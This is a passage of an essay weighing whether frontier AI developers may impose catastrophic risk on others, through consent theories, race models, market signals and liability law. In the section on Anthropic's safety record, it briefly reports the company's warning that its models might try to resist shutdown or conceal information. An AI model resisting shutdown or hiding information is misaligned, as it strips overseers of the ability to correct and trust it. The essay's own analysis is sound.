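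Rights also raise a problem that Robert Nozick posed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which is how small the chance of killing someone must be before imposing it no longer violates their rights. The threshold can't be zero, because then nobody could drive in a town where other people live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Nozick did not think a cut-off at some low probability would fit the rights tradition either. People who believe in strong rights don't exempt harms as small as the theft of a penny, so it is hard to see why they should exempt small chances of harm. Steigleder says in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond sketches.

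Critics of AI companies can still rely on a theory that doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million risk violates anyone's rights, as long as it rules out a risk of 10%. Similarly, one can recognise a tall man without knowing the exact height at which men become tall. Developers who, like Amodei, estimate a high risk have the most need to answer these critics.

### A dying patient and a healthy child

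Under contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. An action is wrong if any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the idea with Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. On this view, killing Bob is wrong because he has a stronger objection to dying than any one of them has to being uncomfortable, and the ten million can't add their objections together.

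When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists disagree about what each person may object to. Johann Frick judges a choice by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses his best-known example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick chooses the second, because it gives every child better prospects. Contractualists who judge by outcomes choose the first, because the second will almost certainly leave some children dead, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

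Suppose launching an advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If it goes well, it will cure a patient who would otherwise die within a year, but do nothing for a healthy child.

| Years left to live | Patient | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Without the launch | 1 | 70 |
| If the launch succeeds | 20 | 70 |
| Average with a 5% risk | 19 | 66.5 |
| Gain or loss | +18 | −3.5 |

The patient has the stronger case if we judge by each person's prospects. The patient would lose 18 years on average under a ban, while the child would lose three and a half under a launch. The patient's objection remains stronger until the risk reaches 21%. This result supports defenders of AI, and it holds even if the child doesn't benefit.

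Judging by outcomes seems to favour the child, who would lose 70 years in a catastrophe, while the patient would lose 19 without the cure. But this view usually counts a harm in full only if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. Endörfer discusses ten million people who live under flight paths, never fly, and each have a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt, so the injuries count in full. Extinction is different, because either everyone dies or nobody does, and in this example there is a 95% chance that nobody will. Endörfer allows that the outcome view might then discount the harm by its probability, which brings the child's objection back to three and a half years.

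A view that would forbid air travel might therefore permit a 5% risk of extinction. It is stricter about the ordinary harms of AI, such as hacking and scams, because with a billion users somebody is almost certain to get badly hurt. Endörfer thinks that compensating the victims can make such activities acceptable. An Amish farmer who loses an arm to a piece of falling aircraft should receive full compensation for the arm, however unlikely the accident was. AI companies could likewise compensate a hospital that loses money to hackers, but they could not compensate anyone for extinction.

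The case for the patient also depends on ignoring how many people are on each side. If one patient stood to gain 18 years and a billion children stood to lose three and a half years each, the comparison between individuals would come out the same. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran uses this feature of such views to argue against longtermism, which gives great weight to the very long-term future. A *Summary* of another of her papers describes a choice between almost certainly saving ten patients by treating them and funding AI safety research in a country where 100 million people each have a one-in-a-million risk of dying. If the research halved the risk, it would save 50 lives on average, but each patient has a far stronger claim than any one member of the public.

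Some philosophers take such cases as a reason to let small risks add up. Tomi Francis argues that it is sometimes right to protect very many people from a small risk of serious harm rather than save a few people from the same harm for certain. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues instead that contractualists must prioritise people we know to exist over possible victims who may never exist. That would favour the patient, who is certainly ill, over the victims of a disaster that may not happen.

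Rüger objects that judging by prospects gives too much weight to not knowing who the victim is. In his example, a villain will either kill one of 26 hostages or disfigure the other 25, and we must choose which. If we can see which hostage would die, Frick's view implies that we should save her. If the hostages are in opaque boxes and nobody knows who is in the dangerous one, it implies that we should let her die, because each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the victim. Rüger can't see why the boxes should matter. The people whom AI will harm are similarly hard to identify in advance, and that shouldn't make it easier to justify harming them.

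A defender can improve the example by letting the child benefit too. If a successful launch gave the child an extra 20 years, its life expectancy would rise from 70 years to 85.5 despite the risk. Frick's defence of the vaccine would then apply, because the launch would be in everyone's interest, judged beforehand. This is a better argument for going ahead than the companies' sales figures, but it works only if there is no safer way to get the same cures.

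People may also care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom, whose comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery supports the patient's side, notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait. He also considers the view that dying before about 70 is unfortunate but living far longer is not much of a gain. On that view, the child's interests would count for more and the best time to launch superintelligence would be much later. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure.

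Häggström complains in his reply to Bostrom that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, since a surgeon normally asks the patient first and operates only on that patient. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone would be an extreme case of it.

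Philosophers sometimes ask what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average result, and John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the original example, people using Harsanyi's rule would agree to a launch only if there were no more than five healthy children for each dying patient. People using Rawls's rule would probably refuse, because dying at once is worse than having a year to live. Whether people would hypothetically consent therefore depends on which rule we assume they would use.

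### Everyone's veto

The strongest reply to this argument is that nobody lives by such a strict standard of consent. Hansson points out that if every person could veto every risk, anyone in town could stop everyone else from driving, and neighbours could stop one another from burning coal for heat. He calls the result "a society of stalemates." Most industry would be illegal, including many factories that make medicines.

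Aaronson makes the same point about history. When people ask who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models to an unsuspecting world, he replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars. He also asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. In his view, refusing a technology can be dangerous too, because the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world but made it more dependent on fossil fuels.

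People who buy no AI products may also gain from them. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could benefit from a malaria drug that AI helped to discover, or from faster growth in the countries that buy his crops. If those gains are large enough, the risk may be worthwhile for him too, though anyone who defends the risk on these grounds has replaced the market justification with a better argument.

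Earlier inventors did not ask for permission, but few of them thought they had a sizeable chance of killing everyone. A motorist imposes a tiny risk on each pedestrian, and pedestrians can usually drive too if they want to. An answer to the veto problem therefore has to explain why driving is acceptable without accepting every imposed risk, and the same explanation has to help us judge frontier AI.

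### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He then looks for a rule for when they do. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, since that would allow some people to profit by endangering others. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because even a stranger's drive through Stockholm puts people at risk without benefiting them.

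But he does gain from an arrangement in which everyone may drive. People can also exchange different risks. One person may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while using the products of another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Such exchanges can benefit everyone and still be unfair. If an upper class leaves all the dangerous work to a lower class, the workers might be slightly better off than they would be outside society, while the upper class lives very well. Hansson's final rule excludes this, because it lets others expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of shared risks that leaves her better off.

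Under the rule, a developer must be able to explain to any particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith, why it is acceptable to expose her to the risk. It is not enough to prove that AI is worth the risk to the world as a whole.

Suppose Ms Smith has 40 years left to live and never uses AI. A 1% risk of extinction shortens her life expectancy by about five months. To make up for that, she would need to expect a benefit worth at least as much, through better medicine or a higher income. A child with 70 years left would need a benefit worth more than eight months. These benefits are large, but not absurd for a technology that might cure major diseases. At a 10% risk, Ms Smith would need well over four extra years, and the developer would need strong evidence that AI would provide them.

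Benefits that only offset Ms Smith's risk would not be enough, because Hansson also requires that she get a fair share of them. If AI made its owners trillions of dollars and gave her six extra months, she would be in much the same position as the workers in his unequal society. Meeting the rule would probably require cheap access to new medicines everywhere and sharing the profits beyond shareholders and their countries. Developers would also have to take the safer route whenever it offered her nearly the same benefits, since otherwise the extra risk would serve them and not her.

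Even this generous rule is hard to apply to extinction, because exchanging ordinary risks works when society outlasts each accident. After a bad year on the roads, a government can lower the speed limit, and people who were unlucky in one exchange may do well from others. Extinction would end every exchange at once and leave no chance to correct an unfair one. Ms Smith therefore has reason to want much stronger proof from an AI developer than from a motorist.

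Frontier AI does not meet Hansson's standard today. Its benefits to people who don't use it are mostly still to come, nobody has promised them a share, and AI companies largely decide which risks are acceptable. None of these failings is inherent in the technology, so the standard does not rule out frontier AI, though it is demanding.

### Collective consent

Häggström agrees that a veto for everyone would amount to prohibition. He also accepts the philosopher's objection that anything less isn't really informed consent, since some people will have to live with a risk they rejected. His alternative is collective consent through democratic institutions. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, but in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

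Governments have begun to address who sets the limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on such thresholds too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the thresholds should come from discussions among many groups and should leave a margin of safety because the estimates are so uncertain. Voters still had little guidance two years after Seoul, when Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks and warned that some of the industry's safety practices may undermine established methods.

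A vote in one country would also leave most of the people at risk without a say. The leading companies are American, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. They could legitimately accept a danger that stayed within their borders, as Congress more or less did when it limited liability for nuclear accidents. But they can't consent to extinction for people in India or Nigeria, just as a taxi passenger can't consent for people in other cars.

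Häggström has since proposed that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold such a vote. Governments might consent for their citizens by treaty, but many of them are not democratic, and a rule requiring every government to agree would bring back the veto. Children and future generations couldn't vote. Polls in which people say that AI is moving too fast are a poor substitute, because respondents don't accept or refuse a particular risk.

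His proposal also makes not building superintelligence the default, and some people would object that the dying patient never agreed to wait for a global majority. Whether this matters as much as the child's lack of consent depends on whether withholding a possible cure is as bad as endangering someone's life. Most people think it isn't, though few would say the patient has no complaint.

Häggström favours a more practical route, in which the United States regulates strictly and binding international agreements soon follow. The usual objection is that China would carry on regardless. He replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. However, a government that wants to avoid extinction could still underestimate the risk.

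A country that acts before others do can more easily justify restricting frontier AI than launching it. People abroad have no vote in Congress, but Congress doesn't need their permission to stop American companies from endangering them. They could still complain that the slower pace had delayed a cure. If Congress let the companies go ahead, it would be accepting a risk to the lives of people abroad, which American voters have no authority to accept for them.

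## Anthropic's case that commercial success pays for safety

Anthropic treats revenue as a means to making AI safer. It doesn't claim that its customers can consent to the risks for everyone else, or that what they pay outweighs the danger.

### A calculated bet

Anthropic makes the argument most briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave and which it uses to train them. The company thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Commercial success is central to the plan because it lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and the industry's norms.

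Anthropic also accepts that commercial success brings competitive pressure, and says it must be willing to give up that success whenever its mission requires. It believes a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It also warns that its commercial incentives might affect the character it gives Claude. Few companies write this candidly about their main product. But a promise to give up revenue is easy to make before it has to be kept, so Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of its willingness to do so than its constitution.

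Amodei (2026) gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company can therefore lower the risk from its own models and, through what he calls a "Race to the Top", from other companies' models too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His argument is a fair criticism of Häggström's taxi ride, in which the chance of a crash is the same whoever drives.

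The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Anthropic is safer than the developers that would take its place.
3. Revenue buys safety, through research or influence.
4. Taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

None of these depends on what Claude is worth to its customers. Similarly, a charity that sells second-hand clothes to fund cancer research justifies the sales by the research, not by what the clothes are worth to buyers. But unlike the charity, Anthropic raises money by selling and improving the technology it warns about.

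### Would rivals build it anyway?

No single company can prevent powerful AI by refusing to build it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and so would the makers of open models, which anyone can download. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

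Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Amodei for ruling out stronger action on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. A company with Anthropic's influence can affect whether that prediction comes true.

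Governments' first reactions supported Anthropic's premise. In September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Positions have since shifted a little. Amodei reports that the United States has agreed to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, and that a White House accord recommends letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

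The premise also leaves out when AI arrives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If dangerous AI would have arrived a year later without Anthropic, then by Amodei's own reasoning the lost year would matter a great deal, even though AI was coming regardless.

### How much safer Anthropic is

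Anthropic does differ from its competitors on safety in some ways. In a March test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to dissuade the attacker, according to The New Republic. In April the company kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. It was also the first company to commit to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with much the same access as employees.

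Refusing to help an attacker is a different skill from keeping a powerful model under control. Amodei says Anthropic has had incidents like the Hugging Face breach, though less severe. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that the company warns investors its models could try to resist being shut down or conceal information. Outsiders can't easily tell which developer handles these problems best, and the developers may not know either. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that Altman has questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understand each other's safety practices.

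Anthropic should be compared with the companies that would win its customers if it left the market. These would mostly be OpenAI and Google rather than a reckless newcomer. OpenAI has also shelved a model that failed its safety tests. Anthropic may still be safer, but the gap is probably smaller than the phrase "safety-focused" suggests.

Every developer can also make this argument about itself. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to lead alone, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021. Even if each group was right to think itself more careful than the last, the result was three companies racing to build frontier AI instead of one company building it.

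### What the money buys

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in all of 2023 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dina. The best public clue to how much of its effort goes into safety covers a single week in July. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research that week went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

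Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that computing is also an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research relies more on people. The figures cover one week, which may not be typical and came before Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if the industry agreed to slow down.

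Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. If half of that went to AI research, safety's six per cent share would be about $270 million in six months, probably far more than any university could spend on such work. So the premise that revenue pays for safety is true, though limited.

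But the same budget would put about $4.2 billion into making models more capable, nearly sixteen times as much. If all that work adds to the danger, each dollar of safety research has to reduce the danger by about sixteen times as much as each dollar of capability work increases it, or the total danger will grow. Anthropic would answer that some capability work also helps safety, and that the 6% leaves out its influence on other companies.

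Safety researchers have good reason to want frontier models. Amodei says that studying the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, while today's models can teach researchers a lot about what can go wrong. However, researchers can study these models without working for the company that sells them. According to Globaia, the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic between August and October, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. A law could require every developer to give researchers such access.

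Anthropic's spare money also comes mainly from investors, since its sales fell short of its costs in the first nine months of 2026. Investors had put in $141 billion by the end of June, and the company still had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. As with OpenAI, revenue matters mostly because it helps persuade investors to put money in.

The evidence on influence is more encouraging. Soon after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is how the Race to the Top should work, and it required very little computing power. Amodei says a leading company has more influence on others but doesn't need to be leading to have some, so Anthropic could have had some of this influence with much less revenue.

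### The cost of being ahead

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic once took more care to avoid this. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until the following year. The delay was a real sacrifice, and Amodei says the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many other times.

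Anthropic's income now depends on releasing new models. More than 80% of last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers might stay with an older Claude for a while, but not for long if rivals offered something much better. This is awkward for the instrumental argument, because Anthropic needs revenue to pay for safety and needs more powerful models to earn that revenue.

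Customers also pay for a product that speeds up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers.

Whether Anthropic's participation makes the world safer depends on two quantities. Let a be the proportion by which it raises the risk by speeding up the race, and s the proportion by which its safety work and influence then lower it. Taking part reduces the risk if:

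(1 + a) × (1 − s) < 1

If Anthropic's safety efforts cut the risk by 20%, they offset an increase of up to 25% from faster development. Nobody has measured either quantity. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic's own pace, not how much faster its rivals went because of it.

Critics think a is large. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A defender can reply that OpenAI and Google would be racing each other anyway, so a third competitor changes little. That reply was more convincing when Anthropic was a small company following the leaders.

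### Developers would die too

People sometimes object that extinction isn't an externality, because AI executives and their families would die too. This gives developers a reason for caution that a factory owner living upstream of the factory's waste doesn't have, and makes it hard to believe that they simply don't care.

The reply is that each developer bears only a tiny share of the loss. If everyone died, Anthropic's employees, who number about 5,300, would be about one in 1.5 million of the dead. At the American value of $10 million per life, a 1% risk of extinction costs the world's eight billion people $800 trillion. A founder who valued her own life at $1 billion would count the same risk to herself as a $10 million loss. Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept shares worth more than $18 billion after the company went public.

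Anthropic's founders may not be motivated by money. By Jones's reasoning, a billionaire gains little from another billion, and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone with that history may, for reasons that deserve respect, accept a higher risk than other people would, but those people face the same risk.

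A developer's fear of death also matters less when rivals will go ahead anyway. A developer who quits removes only the danger their own work adds, is still nearly as likely to die, and gives up any chance of winning.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model this problem mathematically. In their model, several firms race to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in "doom" but delays its arrival.

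When more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

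A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Reaching AGI first is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300, whoever causes it. The danger rises with the number of firms:

| Firms in the race | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of reaching AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 24% | +4 |
| 4 | 28% | −12 |

With four equal firms, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects to lose 66 overall. A firm that drops out expects to lose 72, because the other three carry on. So each firm stays in, even though all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. The critical number here is between three and four, but a larger prize or a milder catastrophe would raise it, and nobody knows what it is for the real industry.

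Whether revenue pays for safety, as Anthropic claims, could depend on how many serious competitors there are. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can afford to spend more on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Alberto counts only two firms at the frontier, Anthropic and OpenAI, which would favour Anthropic's case, but Google and several Chinese companies are not far behind.

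Two other results are more favorable to Anthropic. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Anthropic describes itself as something like a private version of such a project, although a government project wouldn't need to keep selling new models to survive.

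The model also explains how executives can sincerely call for regulation while racing as hard as they can, since common rules would free all of them from the pressure to cut corners.

### Who could slow Anthropic down

Anthropic had to tell investors about its plans and the risks in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. The risks take up 93 of the 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such filings normally contain long lists of risks, but David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was no ordinary technology risk, because Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety.

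Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. A prospectus is weak evidence of a company's deepest convictions, because the company writes it to attract investors and avoid being sued by them.

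How Anthropic divides power is more informative. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove most of the board. The New Republic, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic, contrasts this with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone controls 60.4% of the votes.

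However, Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a sound governance body but not really an AI safety body. *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Amazon and Alphabet together hold about two-thirds of the non-voting stock.

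Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the founders to race, which protects safety as long as the founders want to be careful. If the founders don't, few people outside the company could stop them. Karpf mainly objects to leaving such decisions to Amodei at all.

Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". According to Mowshowitz, it doesn't plan to slow frontier development alone and wants any limits to apply to the whole industry. He describes the core of its business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In November Amodei, the chief executive, proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is striking that he wants the law to limit part of his own company's plan, though the race model shows how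 a company could sincerely want both the plan and the limit.

Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and for longer if safety progress was too slow. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice and better evidence than any statement of principle.

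The six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration, though. A company moving at twice its old speed would have to stop for half of every year to return to its old average pace, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. Anthropic also delayed only one stage of one model's development.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would be very expensive, because the company has committed to spending more than $70 billion on computing in the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. But it had about $132 billion in June and has since raised about $90 billion more. It could pay next year's computing bills without any customers, so it could afford a long pause, though not a permanent stop without revenue or new investors.

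By contrast, Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public this year, citing safety concerns. He may also have had commercial reasons, and Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wants to see how investors respond to Anthropic.

### Why a share price can't register extinction

Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares. The company sold them at $83 each on November 18, and the offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. That is nearly three times what customers paid the company in the first nine months of the year. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 the following week but closed at $126 on December 4, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion.

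Anthropic's share price doesn't show that investors have read 93 pages of warnings and decided that the danger is small, because no asset pays out after human extinction. Mowshowitz illustrates this by comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Suppose a bond will pay $100 in five years. Under a careful plan, an AI company's share will also be worth $100 by then. Under a reckless plan, it will be worth $150 unless everyone has died, which has a 10% chance of happening. Buying the bond instead of the share doesn't lower an investor's risk of dying under the reckless plan, and it leaves her with less money if she survives. The share should therefore sell for about the same as the bond under the careful plan and about one and a half times as much under the reckless one, so the market rewards the reckless plan even though it may kill the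 investor.

An investor can't profit by betting on extinction. Short sellers make money when a company's share price falls, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay them, and they couldn't spend the money. Investors lose nothing extra by ignoring the risk, even if they believe it is large.

Share prices do respond to smaller disasters, because shareholders survive to bear the losses. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the judgment-proof problem applies again. For example, Anthropic's market value is about a sixth of the official value of a million lives.

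Caution doesn't always lower a company's share price. In June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to humanity might make some investors value the shares less. But the shares rose 15.9% in a day when Amodei announced the training delay. They were also joining a major stock index, and an analyst had forecast strong growth, which may explain part of the rise. Perhaps investors also thought that a more careful Anthropic would face fewer lawsuits and less hostile regulation. We can't tell from the rise whether they thought extinction had become less likely.

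### Interest rates as a clue

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy or to kill everyone. People who expect to be far richer soon, or expect the world to end, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract their money.

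In a standard model, the real interest rate is roughly:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience. As in Jones's model, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and γ is risk aversion. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, γ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate should rise to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but the extinction risk rises to 1% a year, the rate should be 4%.

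Chow and colleagues find that expectations of faster growth go with higher long-term real interest rates across countries. When they first made the argument in early 2023, rates were low, so they concluded that markets expected neither outcome within about 30 years. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term rates on American bonds fell, on average, after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this means investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

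Interest rates are a better measure of investors' fear of extinction than share prices, but not a very good one. Hope of great wealth and fear of death both push rates up, so a rise doesn't show which one caused it. Many serious risks would also move rates too little to notice. The median AI researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. Spread over a century, that would add only about 0.05 percentage points to rates, which is about as much as they can move on an ordinary day. A 10% chance within ten years would add about one percentage point, which investors would notice but might attribute to the AI industry's heavy borrowing for data centres.

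## Proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk

Share prices and interest rates leave out most of the danger from frontier AI, but a law could make developers pay for it. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion from a new model, and the model adds $2 billion of expected harm to other people. If the company has to pay the $2 billion, it still earns $3 billion and goes ahead. If the expected harm is $8 billion, the company would lose money, so it has a reason to stop. Profit would then be evidence that a model does more good than harm. Some worthwhile models would still be unprofitable, because companies capture only part of the value they create.

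### What the law requires now

Under ordinary American law, victims of an AI accident usually have to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, a developer that ran the usual tests would probably not be liable if a criminal bypassed its safeguards. Victims can't argue that the developer should never have built the model, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. They can win punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only if the developer acted maliciously or recklessly.

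Negligence law can still require more than an industry's usual practice. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary AI safety standards could carry legal weight in the same way.

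California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and neither law requires developers to insure against a catastrophe.

The European Union abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence, though they must show that a defect caused the harm. The EU's AI Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risk or face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. None of these rules charges a developer for the expected cost of a catastrophe. A special liability regime for AI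 catastrophes was still a proposal in July 2026, when *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the options.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants the law to impose strict liability, require insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and allow a new kind of punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026).

Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Strict liability would give AI developers a reason to look for better safeguards, whereas negligence law rewards them only for adopting safeguards that are already well established.

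But strict liability can't deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay. A payment or condition can affect a developer's decisions only if it applies while people are still alive to enforce it.

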